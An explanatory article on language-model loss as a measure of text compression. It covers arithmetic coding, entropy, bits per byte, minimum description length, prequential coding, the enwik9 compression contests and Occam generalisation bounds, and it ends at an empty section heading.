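# Compression as a measure of model quality: what it shows about a model's understanding and goals

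## What does it mean for a language model to compress text?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Developers train it on trillions of words, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that the words that actually came next get higher probabilities. The same probabilities make it possible to compress text. If a sender and a receiver have the same model, the sender can transmit only what the receiver needs to correct the model's predictions, which takes fewer bits when the predictions are better. So the prediction loss that developers track during training also measures how much the model could compress the text.

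Information theorists have known about this link since the 1940s. It reached AI policy in November 2026, when OpenAI published loss figures for its own models and its chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by loss and use it to inform shared safety standards. It is much less settled whether loss also reveals anything about a model's understanding or any goals it might have, and that depends on what loss measures.

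### Tokens and code lengths

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole common words, pieces of rarer words, or punctuation marks. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports an average of 4.79 characters per token on ordinary web text. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one.

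Compression here means lossless compression, in which the receiver recovers the original exactly. *Data Compression Explained* (Mahoney, 2010) describes every such compressor as having a model, which estimates how likely each symbol is, and a coder, which gives likely symbols short codes. Morse code works this way, with short signals for E and T and long ones for Q and Z. The best possible code length for a symbol of probability p is −log₂ p bits, also known as the symbol's surprisal. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/1024 takes ten, and one that was certain takes none.

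No method can shorten every text. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings, so a compressor that shortened all of them would have to give two texts the same code. Mahoney calculates that fewer than 0.4% of strings can be shortened by even one byte. A compressor in effect predicts which texts will occur, and a language model does this in great detail.

### Arithmetic coding on a three-token message

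Ideal code lengths are rarely whole numbers, but a codeword must contain a whole number of bits. In Mahoney's example, each digit in a decimal string has probability 1/10, so its ideal code length is 3.32 bits. Giving each digit its own codeword takes 3.4 bits per digit on average. Using codewords for pairs of digits reduces this to 3.36, and using codewords for triples brings it closer still to the ideal. Arithmetic coding extends this approach by assigning one codeword to the whole message.

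An arithmetic coder represents a message as a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the vocabulary in a fixed order and divides the current interval into slices, one per token, each with a width proportional to that token's probability. It then selects the slice for the token that occurs and divides that slice the same way, using the model's new probabilities.

For example, a model might give the three tokens of a message the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, in that order. The first token's slice could be the upper half of the line, the second token's the second quarter of that half, and the third token's the fifth eighth of that quarter.

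| Token's probability | New interval | Width | Binary digits now fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.625 to 0.75 | 1/8 | 101 |
| 1/8 | 0.6875 to 0.703125 | 1/64 | 101100 |

The final interval's width is the product of the three probabilities, 1/64, or 2⁻⁶. The interval contains exactly the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with 101100, so those six digits identify it. The message therefore takes 6 bits, the sum of the three code lengths (1 + 2 + 3). Without a model, identifying three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,278 would take about 50 bits.

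To decode, the receiver runs the same model from the start. The number 0.6875 lies in the upper half of the line, so the first token is the one assigned to that half. The receiver gives that token to the model, gets the next set of probabilities, draws the same slices as the sender did, and continues until it has decoded three tokens.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described the same arrangement with people in place of machines in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and wrote a dash for each correct guess and the right letter for each wrong one. The subject guessed 89 of the 129 letters correctly. An "identical twin" of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could restore the passage from the dashes and corrections alone.

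The probabilities in the three-token message are convenient ones, because their slices line up with binary fractions. Usually they do not, and the coder needs a little more room to name a number safely inside the interval. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, put the length in general at the code length of the whole message, rounded up, plus one bit, which would make it seven bits here. But this overhead arises once per message, however long the message is. For a text of any size it vanishes, and researchers can skip the coder and estimate the compressed size directly from the loss, a shortcut that *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) sets out for sound recordings. (The calculation assumes that the receiver already has the model, which usually takes up far more space than the text.)

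### Loss and perplexity

The loss is the average code length per token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the computation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and it does the same for every other target token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

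The three-token message took 6 bits in total, so the loss was 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, per token. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2² = 4, or equally e to the power 1.39. A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens each time. Log-perplexity, the term in OpenAI's publication, is another name for the loss. Pretraining minimises this loss, so, as Delétang and colleagues observe, the standard way of training a language model already trains it for maximum compression.

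### Entropy, and a floor that nobody can locate

A model's average loss can go no lower than the entropy of the source that produces the text. For example, a source might emit four tokens, A, B, C and D, with true probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A model with exactly these probabilities gives the tokens code lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. The average is 1.75 bits per token, which equals the entropy of the source.

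Now use a model that treats all four tokens as equally likely. Every token costs 2 bits, so the average is 2. This is the cross-entropy of the source and the model, which is what the loss estimates. The excess of 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, the price of coding with the wrong probabilities. A model can also do worse than this know-nothing one. If it has A and D the wrong way round, with 1/8 for A and 1/2 for D, the average rises to 2.5 bits and the KL divergence to 0.75. In general:

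cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the source. Probabilities must sum to one, so shortening the code for one token means lengthening the code for another, and the average code is shortest when each token's probability equals the frequency with which it occurs. That shortest average length is the entropy of the source, and Shannon's source coding theorem shows that no lossless code can have a shorter one. Because this limit applies to the average over everything the source might produce, a model can still encode a single passage in fewer bits by luck, or because the passage was in its training data.

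Training can reduce only the KL divergence, because the entropy is a property of the text. When two models are scored on the same text, the entropy cancels, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences. We can therefore compare the models without knowing the entropy, but we can't tell from the comparison how far either model's loss is above it.

The entropy of English, the lowest average loss a model could reach, is unknown because nobody knows the true probabilities of English text. Any model's loss gives only an upper bound. Shannon started from 4.7 bits per letter for 26 equally likely letters, which fell to 4.14 when he counted how often each letter occurs and to about 3.3 with statistics on groups of three letters. He also had people guess the next letter after seeing about 100 preceding ones, and estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3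 bits per letter. A later reanalysis, *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, put it below about 1.1 bits per character, which the best language models of the time had not yet reached.

Models have since passed that level. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, used the open Qwen3 models to compress news articles from 2026, a year after the models' weights were released. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte, and one with 14 billion needed 0.60, compared with 3.03 for the common compression program gzip. In plain English text, a byte is nearly always one character. The larger model still needed 1.87 bits per byte for James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is written in a half-invented language.

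A fairly small open model already reaches the bottom of Shannon's range for the entropy of English. The comparison is loose, because Shannon's alphabet had no capitals or punctuation, and his range was for about 100 letters of context. Scheibner and colleagues found that the code lengths of four models on web text were still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. This is compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero as texts grow longer, though poetry did seem to reach a plateau. An improvement from 0.60 to 0.55 bits per byte removes a twelfth of what remains to be learned if the entropy is near zero, but most of it if the entropy is 0.54.

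### From loss per token to bits per byte

Loss per token depends on how much text a token covers. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers convert it into bits per byte of raw text:

bits per byte = (loss in nats ÷ ln 2) × (number of tokens ÷ number of bytes)

For example, *Byte Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to 18,523 held-out documents. With a loss of 2.0 nats per token and 4 bytes per token, the model needs 2.0 ÷ 0.693, or 2.89 bits per token. Dividing by 4 gives about 0.72 bits per byte. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so this model would shrink a file to about 9% of its size.

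A rival model whose tokens cover 5 bytes each might have a loss of 2.3 nats per token, 15% higher than the first model's 2.0. It would still compress the same text into about 8% less space, at 0.66 bits per byte. Its tokens are harder to predict because each one carries more text, but there are fewer of them. Comparing the losses per token would therefore rank the two models in the wrong order.

The conversion must use the number of bytes per token in the text being scored. For OLMo 2, Scheibner and colleagues found 4.79 characters per token in web pages but only 3.93 in a poetry collection.

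Bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it "tokenizer-agnostic". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using untrained models that give every token the same probability. A tokenizer-neutral score should presumably be equally bad for all such models, but their bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte and raises the logarithm, and the two effects do not cancel. With a standard type of tokenizer, the score was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 on English web text, 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian. Two published English tokenizers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

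An untrained model can score below 8 bits per byte on ordinary text because its tokenizer was learned from data. The tokenizer represents frequent strings as single tokens, so even guessing uniformly among tokens gives ordinary text a higher probability than gibberish. If the tokenizer instead cut text into blocks of a fixed number of bytes, every untrained model would score exactly 8.

Schaeffer and Koyejo go on to prove that no score can have all three of these desirable properties when untrained models differ in their predictions: only the true probabilities score best, systems that give every text the same probability score the same, and untrained models tie. Bits per byte lacks the third. That seems the right one to give up when measuring compression, because the tokenizer is part of the compressor. But a gap in bits per byte between two companies' models then reflects their tokenizers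 as well as their networks, and some of it may have nothing to do with what the networks learned.

### How exact is the equivalence?

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. Turning a compressor into a predictor is harder. Delétang and colleagues tried this with ordinary compressors such as gzip. They appended each possible next symbol to the text, measured how many bits this added to the compressed file, and gave higher probabilities to the symbols that added fewer bits. These predictors perform poorly compared with language models. File sizes are whole numbers of bits, so the method can only roughly represent probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4, and the error recurs at every token.

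Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, found the condition under which the two really are equivalent. The compressor must be monotone, or order-preserving: if one text comes before another in dictionary order, its codeword must come before the other's too. Arithmetic coding meets this condition, since its slices lie along the number line in vocabulary order. Call a predictor or a compressor δ-optimal if its average cost for a complete text is at most δ bits above the entropy. The theorem, which concerns methods that run in a practical (polynomial) amount of time, then has two halves:

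- From a δ-optimal predictor one can build an order-preserving compressor that is (δ + 2)-optimal.
- From a δ-optimal order-preserving compressor one can build a δ-optimal predictor.

The 2-bit gap comes from rounding in arithmetic coding. It applies once to the whole text, not to each token, so it is negligible for a book.

Feeding random coin flips to the decompressor turns it into a predictor. A text whose codeword is k bits long comes out with probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, because that is how often the flips begin with its codeword. The predictor's loss is therefore no greater than the compressor's code length. Texts with the same beginning are adjacent in dictionary order, so if the code preserves that order, the coin-flip sequences that produce them form one unbroken block. A binary search finds the two ends of the block quickly, without listing every possible text, and the block's size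 gives the probability of that beginning. Dividing the probability of a beginning one token longer by the probability of the original gives the chance that the added token comes next.

No proof can do without the condition if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Much of cryptography assumes that they exist, but nobody has proved it, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. If they do exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Mazor and colleagues use such a generator to build their counterexample. Each message consists of 2n pseudorandom bits followed by the n-bit seed that generated them. A compressor can keep just the seed and regenerate the rest, so the message compresses to n bits, which is exactly the entropy.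 An efficient predictor working from left to right reaches the pseudorandom bits first and cannot distinguish them from noise, so it has an excess loss of nearly n bits. If the seed came first, the predictor could compute the other bits from it and avoid this loss.

If not even weakened one-way functions exist, then any efficient compressor yields a predictor that is nearly as good, with a small statistical error. Most cryptographers expect that such functions do exist. A low loss guarantees that a language model can compress text well, but an excellent compressor of some other design need not contain a usable predictor.

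### Base models and post-trained models

All of this applies most directly to a base model, which has only been pretrained on text. A base model continues any text it is given, so it treats an instruction as more text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses, still using the next-token loss, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. Raschka summarizes post-training as giving the model access to knowledge it gained in pretraining.

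The distinction matters because post-training changes a model's probabilities for reasons other than predicting text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' outputs strayed from target probabilities, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. For the OLMo-2 family, the distance was 0.236 in the base model and grew at every later stage, reaching 0.442 at the end. The experiment tested sampling, not loss on ordinary text, but it suggests why a finished assistant is awkward to score as a compressor.

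Published loss records therefore tend to cover base models. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's record covers 13 base models, scored on held-out code from the company's own codebase. But people use the post-trained versions, which can improve while the base model's loss stays the same. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open reasoning models, scores on a general capabilities index rose about half as fast at a fixed base-model perplexity as at the open-model frontier.

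### Why compression came to look like intelligence

The subjects in Shannon's guessing game predicted text well because English speakers have an enormous implicit knowledge of the language's words, idioms, clichés and grammar. Their mistakes were most frequent at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the line of thought could branch. Mahoney points out that efficient and optimal coders already exist, so all the remaining difficulty of compression lies in the model, and the perfect model is provably impossible to compute. He therefore regards prediction as a problem for artificial intelligence.

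The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who co-wrote *Language Modeling Is Compression*, based his theory of universal intelligence on an ideal predictor that combines every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. In his view, a model that compresses well also does well on data it has not seen. He also introduced a standard compression test, which uses the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. Pachocki's case for tracking perplexity belongs to this tradition.

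Schaeffer and Koyejo doubt that the traditional link between compression and intelligence holds for existing models. They conjecture that the two coincide only when a model's predictions are already close to the true probabilities. For other models, they think intelligence means telling the right continuation from plausible wrong ones, and that a model can save many bits by better predicting the format and wording of an answer without getting any better at choosing the right one.

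## Does the size of the model itself count?

The three-token message took only six bits because the receiver already had the model. At two bytes for each weight, or parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB. Sending the model along with a compressed 1 GB file would therefore take more data than sending the original file, however well the model predicts.

Researchers report compression in two ways. The free-model convention counts only the bits for the data, as published figures for loss and bits per byte normally do. The full-cost convention adds the size of the model, or whatever else the receiver needs to decode the data. Delétang and colleagues calculated both for enwik9, the billion-byte Wikipedia file from Hutter's compression test. Meta's open model Llama 2 7B reduced the file to 8.9% of its size, while gzip reduced it to 32.3%. Adding Llama's 14 GB of weights raised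 its figure to 1,408.9%. Delétang and colleagues also trained a Transformer (the network design behind most language models) with only 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the file. Counting its weights raised its figure only from 17.0% to 17.7%.

The weights have a fixed size, so their share of the total compressed size falls as the amount of data grows. On a megabyte of news, counting the weights raises Greene's score for the smallest Qwen3 model from 0.80 bits per byte to 4,801. By extrapolation, the model would compress better than the ordinary compressor zstd, even with its weights counted, after about 2.88 GB of similar text. For a whole training corpus, the weights add little to the total. Ten trillion tokens of 4 bytes each make 40 TB of text, which compresses to 3 TB at 0.6 bits per byte. The 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-parameter model would add less than 5% to that.

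If the model's size isn't counted, a program that stores the whole file and prints it on request scores zero bits. Counting the size prevents this, but so does testing on text written after training ended, which makes it defensible to leave the size out for held-out data. The same weights can also compress any number of other texts, and even images and sound, so it would be odd to add their full size to the compressed size of one small file.

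### The shortest program

The most complete count is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the data and stops, which is called the data's Kolmogorov complexity. The decimal string in Mahoney's coding example is the digits of π. A model that treats all ten digits as equally likely needs 3.32 million bits to encode a million of them, but a program of a few hundred characters can calculate them all.

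The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount. Adding an interpreter lets a program written in one language run in another, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the data.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a billion bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a billion bits, which is a contradiction. Any program that reproduces the data gives an upper bound on the data's complexity, but there is no general method to find how much shorter the shortest one is.

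### Minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle (MDL), from 1978, replaces the search over all programs with a search over a chosen family of models. It selects the model with the smallest total:

description length = bits for the model + bits for the data given the model

Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses. A model of a fair coin needs 1,000 bits to encode the sequence. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 needs 881, plus the bits to state the 0.7. As *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, this kind of code must fix a finite precision for its parameters. Five bits can specify one of 32 evenly spaced values. The nearest to 0.7 is about 0.703, which gives a total of about 886 bits. Using 32 bits for the probability would raise the total to 913 and shorten the rest of the message by less than a tenth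 of a bit.

In well-behaved statistical models, the extra cost is about ½ log₂ N bits per parameter for N observations, which is 5 bits for 1,000 tosses. A more complicated model must save at least that much on the data to be worth choosing. (Model size also enters some mathematical guarantees about performance on new data.)

### Three ways to charge for a neural network

A network has millions of parameters, and the number of bits needed to convey them depends heavily on the method the sender uses. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares several methods on image classification. The sender and receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. The datasets are MNIST, with 60,000 handwritten digits for training, and CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. With no model, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32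 bits, so the labels take 199,000 bits for MNIST and 166,000 for CIFAR-10. A method compresses the labels only if it uses fewer bits than this in total, including any bits used to convey the network.

A two-part code, like the one in the coin example, sends the trained weights and then the labels, coded with the network's predictions. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to send, about 200 times as many as sending the CIFAR-10 labels without a model. Engineers can shrink networks effectively by deleting or rounding weights, but Blier and Ollivier found that the shrunken networks in earlier papers still took more bits than the labels.

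**The variational code** sends each weight only as precisely as the data require. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training then finds a range of good values for each weight instead of a single one. Suppose that the prior treats 1,024 values of a weight as equally likely and that 64 of them work equally well. Naming one value takes 10 bits. But the sender is free to choose any of the 64, and can let 6 bits of some other message decide which. The receiver decodes the labels, repeats the sender's training to find the same 64 values, and recovers the 6 bits from the choice. The weight has therefore cost only 4 bits. Information theorists call this refund the bits-back argument. In general:

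variational code length = KL(trained distribution ‖ prior) + average code length of the labels

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the weights from the distribution the two sides agreed on beforehand. A weight that could take almost any value takes almost no bits to send.

**The prequential code** (from "predictive" and "sequential") never sends weights at all:

1. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks, using the same random seed.
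2. The sender encodes the first batch of labels with the untrained network's predictions, and the receiver decodes them.
3. Both train their networks on that batch in exactly the same way, so the networks stay identical.
4. The sender encodes the next batch with the improved predictions, and so on to the end.

The early labels take more bits to encode than the later ones, and the total is the area under the curve of loss against the number of examples seen. The learning program must also count toward the total, since otherwise someone could hide the data in it. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) suggests using the length of the source code plus the libraries it needs as an upper bound on the program's size.

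A simple learner shows how the model itself adds to the compressed length. It predicts coin tosses from its counts of heads and tails, with one added to each, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2 at first and 2/3 after one head. For eight heads in a row, its predictions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9. Their product is 1/9, so the sequence takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. After the last toss, the learner gives heads a probability of 9/10. If the receiver had started with that final model, the same eight tosses would have taken 1.22 bits.

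The gap of 1.95 bits is the extra code length needed because the model has to be learned from the data. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this gap the regret and treats it as a penalty for complexity, like the first half of a two-part code. On the loss graph, it is the area between the curve and the final loss. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) concludes that a simple model, in this sense, is one that a learner picks up quickly. A network with a billion weights can therefore be simpler than one with a million if it is learned more quickly.

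### What Blier and Ollivier found, and what changed

The prequential code compressed the labels much better. The figures below are in thousands of bits for all the labels. The two-part figures leave out the bits needed to encode the labels themselves, so the true totals would be higher.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
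| Two-part, shrunken network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training explicitly minimises code length. Variational coding also favoured small, inaccurate networks. Its best code for CIFAR-10 came from a network that classified fewer than 70% of new images correctly, compared with 93% for the network that gave the best prequential code. Someone who saw only the variational results could have concluded that accurate networks are too complex to compress anything.

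Blier and Ollivier could not fully explain the gap. The optimisation might have been imperfect, or the bell curves they used for the weights might have been a poor fit to the range of good values. Changing the prior made little difference. Classical theory had given no reason to expect a large gap. Under strong assumptions, all three types of code have nearly the same length, with the usual ½ log₂ N bits per parameter, but deep networks generally violate those assumptions. For MNIST, that rule gives 7.9 bits per parameter, so a network with a million parameters would need about 40 times as many bits as the labels.

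Counting the weights also reveals memorisation. A network can learn random labels for its training images perfectly, and a score that left out the weights would then be close to zero bits. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network on MNIST images with random labels and used a variational code to count the weights, the total ended up the same as with no model, and the weights held no information about the labels. Other methods were very unlikely to do much better. By a counting argument like the one for compressing strings, any given code has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits on random labels.

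The prequential code has its own weakness because a large network can make confident mistakes when it has seen few examples, and the bits wasted on them stay in the total. On CIFAR-10, the best network was predicting better than chance after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 to make up for the bits it had wasted earlier. Switching between models as the data accumulate reduces the problem.

Blier and Ollivier retrained their networks at a few fixed points, so the predictions in between ignored the newest labels. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, instead updated a single network continuously while replaying old examples, and used each new batch to correct the network's confidence before training on it. Their description lengths for standard image datasets were much shorter, so Blier and Ollivier's 2018 figures are best read as upper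 bounds that depended on the methods of the time.

Two-part codes also look less impractical than they did. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the basic method doesn't specify how to encode the model, so the same model can be short under one scheme and very long under another. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this freedom to construct a two-part code in which a solution takes fewer bits to describe when a larger share of the possible weights gives nearly the same predictions. The description length then depends on a quantity called the learning coefficient, which can be much smaller than the parameter count suggests.

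*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that universal two-part codes exist, which compress any dataset at least as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. That constant could still be larger than the dataset. For deep networks, prequential coding is still the easier way to get a short code in practice.

### tufazip: a model that learns while it compresses

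*tufazip* (He, 2026) applies the prequential idea to enwik9. It compresses the 1,000,000,000 bytes of Wikipedia to 105,388,353, or about 0.84 bits per byte, including the decoder and everything it needs. The predictor is a Transformer with 163 million parameters. At two bytes each, the weights would take up 326 MB, three times as much as the whole archive. Even at about 5 bits each, they would fill the archive and leave no room for the text.

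Instead, the archive contains only a starting model. He trained a smaller network with 34 million parameters in advance and reduced it to 4.33 MB, or about one bit per parameter. The decoder copies that network's two trained layers to make the full model's twelve. It then repeatedly decodes some text, trains the model on that text exactly as the encoder did, and uses the updated model to decode the next part. By the end, it has rebuilt all the learned weights without receiving them.

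The program is therefore mostly a prequential code, with a small two-part code at the front. The starting model is about 4% of the total. Including it makes sense only if its better predictions save more than 4.33 MB, mainly at the beginning, when an untrained network's predictions would be close to random.

The drawback is computing time. Downing (2026) reported in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that compression takes about a week on two Nvidia B200 chips. Decompression takes about as long, because the decoder has to repeat the training.

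### The two Wikipedia contests

tufazip competes in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which ranks programs by the size of the compressed enwik9 plus a zip file of the decompressor. Speed and memory do not affect the ranking. In the table of 25 March 2026, the leader was nncp v3.2, a program based on a Transformer, with 107,261,318 bytes. Next came cmix v21, which mixes the predictions of many models, with 108,244,767. An earlier version of the leading program had needed 112,219,309, according to *NNCP v2*.

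tufazip would have topped the March table, but it was second when He submitted it on 7 September. It was the best entry with a neural network as its only predictor. By 21 November, Downing reported, a dozen hybrid compressors could beat it, none of which relied on a neural network alone. On a single gigabyte, where every program has to pay for what it knows, older statistical methods still add something to a neural network.

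The Hutter Prize uses the same file but limits the computing power. An entry may use at most 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk space, and it can't use graphics processors, the chips on which developers train language models. The time limit is about 49 hours on one of the test machines. The program can't read outside data, and the total size includes both the compressor and the self-extracting archive. tufazip would break both the hardware and time limits.

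In April 2026, the prize's website, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, still listed the September 2024 record of 110,793,128 bytes, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set with fx2-cmix. They beat the previous record by 1.59% and received €7,950, since an award is the percentage improvement multiplied by €500,000. The next winner must improve on their record by at least 1%, to below 109,685,197 bytes. Mahoney's benchmark lists fx2-cmix at 110,351,665 bytes because it does not count the compressor.

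These limits leave little room for knowledge acquired in advance. *cmix-obias*, a later submission that builds on fx2-cmix, includes a pretrained neural component whose weights take up 23,002 bytes. Entrants can, however, tune their programs to this one file, and the rules accept a program that fails on every other input. *fx2-cmix*, for example, introduced a new order for the Wikipedia articles. The total still accounts for such tuning, because the program contains the instructions for undoing it and they add to its size. But a record for enwik9 is weak evidence about how well the same program would learn from another text.

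### Stored knowledge or speed of learning

A free-model score measures how much useful knowledge a model has before the test. *ts_zip*, a compressor with a pretrained language model of 169 million parameters, reduces *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from 152,089 bytes to 21,713, less than half the size that the ordinary compressor xz achieves. The model has already learned English and has probably seen this widely copied book. No method that counts the model's size could use that much knowledge to compress so short a text, since even tufazip's starting model is 28 times as large as the book.

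The result is reversed on enwik9, where *ts_zip* needs 135,443,237 bytes without counting its model, about 30 million more than tufazip needs with everything included. The two models are almost the same size, but tufazip's has spent a week adapting to the file's vocabulary, subjects and formatting. At its top speed of a megabyte per second, *ts_zip* could finish the file in under 20 minutes.

A prequential score measures how quickly a learner gets to good predictions, so it can separate models that look the same at the end of training. Bornschein and colleagues combined three handwritten digits in each image, one red, one green and one blue, and labelled the image with the red digit. They trained one network on the red channel alone, another on red and green, and a third on all three. With 100,000 examples, tests on held-out images did not clearly show which network was best, but the red-only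 network's description length was about 300 nats (433 bits) shorter than the others'. Most of that difference arose over roughly the first 2,000 examples, before the other networks learned to ignore the irrelevant digits.

A finished language model's loss doesn't reflect its training history. If two models reach the same loss on the same held-out text, but one needed ten times as much training data, a comparison that doesn't count model size gives them the same score.

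## Why should a shorter description predict new data better?

Out of an enormous number of possible models, training picks the one that fits the training data best. Some of that fit may be luck or memorisation, which won't help with new data. People usually check for this by testing the model on held-out examples, but learning theorists can also get a guarantee using only the training data and the length of the model's description. If a model fits many examples and takes few bits to write down, it will almost certainly do about as well on further examples from the same source.

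There are few short descriptions, so one is unlikely to fit a lot of data by luck. Suppose someone has a rule that predicted ten coin tosses out of ten. If they picked it from a list of 1,024 rules after seeing the tosses, this isn't impressive. Any given rule gets ten fair tosses right one time in 1,024, so a list that long will contain about one perfect rule by luck. Naming a rule on the list takes ten bits. If a rule that short fit a thousand tosses perfectly, luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

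### The Occam bound

The Occam bound, named after Occam's razor, turns this into a formula. It assumes n training examples, drawn independently from the same source. The training error is the share of them that the model gets wrong, and the true error is the share it would get wrong on new data from that source. K is the length of the model's code in bits. With probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

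The proof is short. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, give a version that works for any advance weighting of the models. With code lengths, it goes like this:

1. Take a single model, chosen before anyone has seen the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).
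2. Training chooses its model after seeing the data, so this inequality doesn't apply to the winner. The proof needs a guarantee that holds for every possible model at once.
3. Write the models in a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Random coin flips begin with a given K-bit codeword with probability 2⁻ᴷ, and they can begin with only one, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all the models.
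4. Allow each model a failure probability of δ × 2⁻ᴷ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to this and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. The chance that any model at all exceeds its limit is at most the sum of these allowances (the union bound), which is at most δ.

With a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound adds these amounts to the training error:

| Length of the model (bits) | Added to the training error |
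|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 |
| 32,000,000 | 3.33 |

A 10,000-bit model that gets 5% of its training examples wrong will therefore get at most about 11% of new ones wrong. The last row is a network with a million 32-bit weights, and its error bound is 333%. Learning theorists call a bound vacuous when it is trivially true, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives an error limit above 100% as an example.

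The number of bits per example matters much more than the confidence level. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million changes the first row by less than 0.0001, but even for a model with no training errors, the bound becomes vacuous at about 2.9 bits per example.

There are fewer short models than long ones, so there are fewer chances for a short one to fit the data by accident. The proof does not assume or show that short models are more likely to be true.

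PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" is short for "probably approximately correct") generalise this. They replace the code with a prior, a probability distribution over models fixed before seeing the data, and they can cover a distribution of trained models instead of a single one. The KL divergence between the trained distribution and the prior replaces K ln 2. The variational code uses the same quantity as the description length of a network's weights. For a single model with prior probability 2⁻ᴷ, the divergence equals K ln 2.

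### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff introduced the weighting 2⁻ᴷ in 1964 to define the ideal predictor that Hutter later built on. The predictor gives each program of K bits this weight and discards any program whose output conflicts with the data so far. The total weight of the remaining programs that print a given symbol next determines that symbol's probability.

Suppose the data so far are 010101 and so on for a thousand digits. One program that fits these data prints 01 forever. Another prints 01 a million times and then switches to zeros. The second program has to specify when to switch, and if this takes 20 more bits, it gets about a millionth of the first program's weight.

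If a K-bit program generates the data, this predictor needs at most K bits to encode the whole sequence, however long it is, because it gave that program a weight of 2⁻ᴷ at the start. Unlike the Occam bound, this method doesn't require independent examples. But no computer can run it, as Liao and Gu note in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), so researchers can only approximate it.

### Compressing two datasets together

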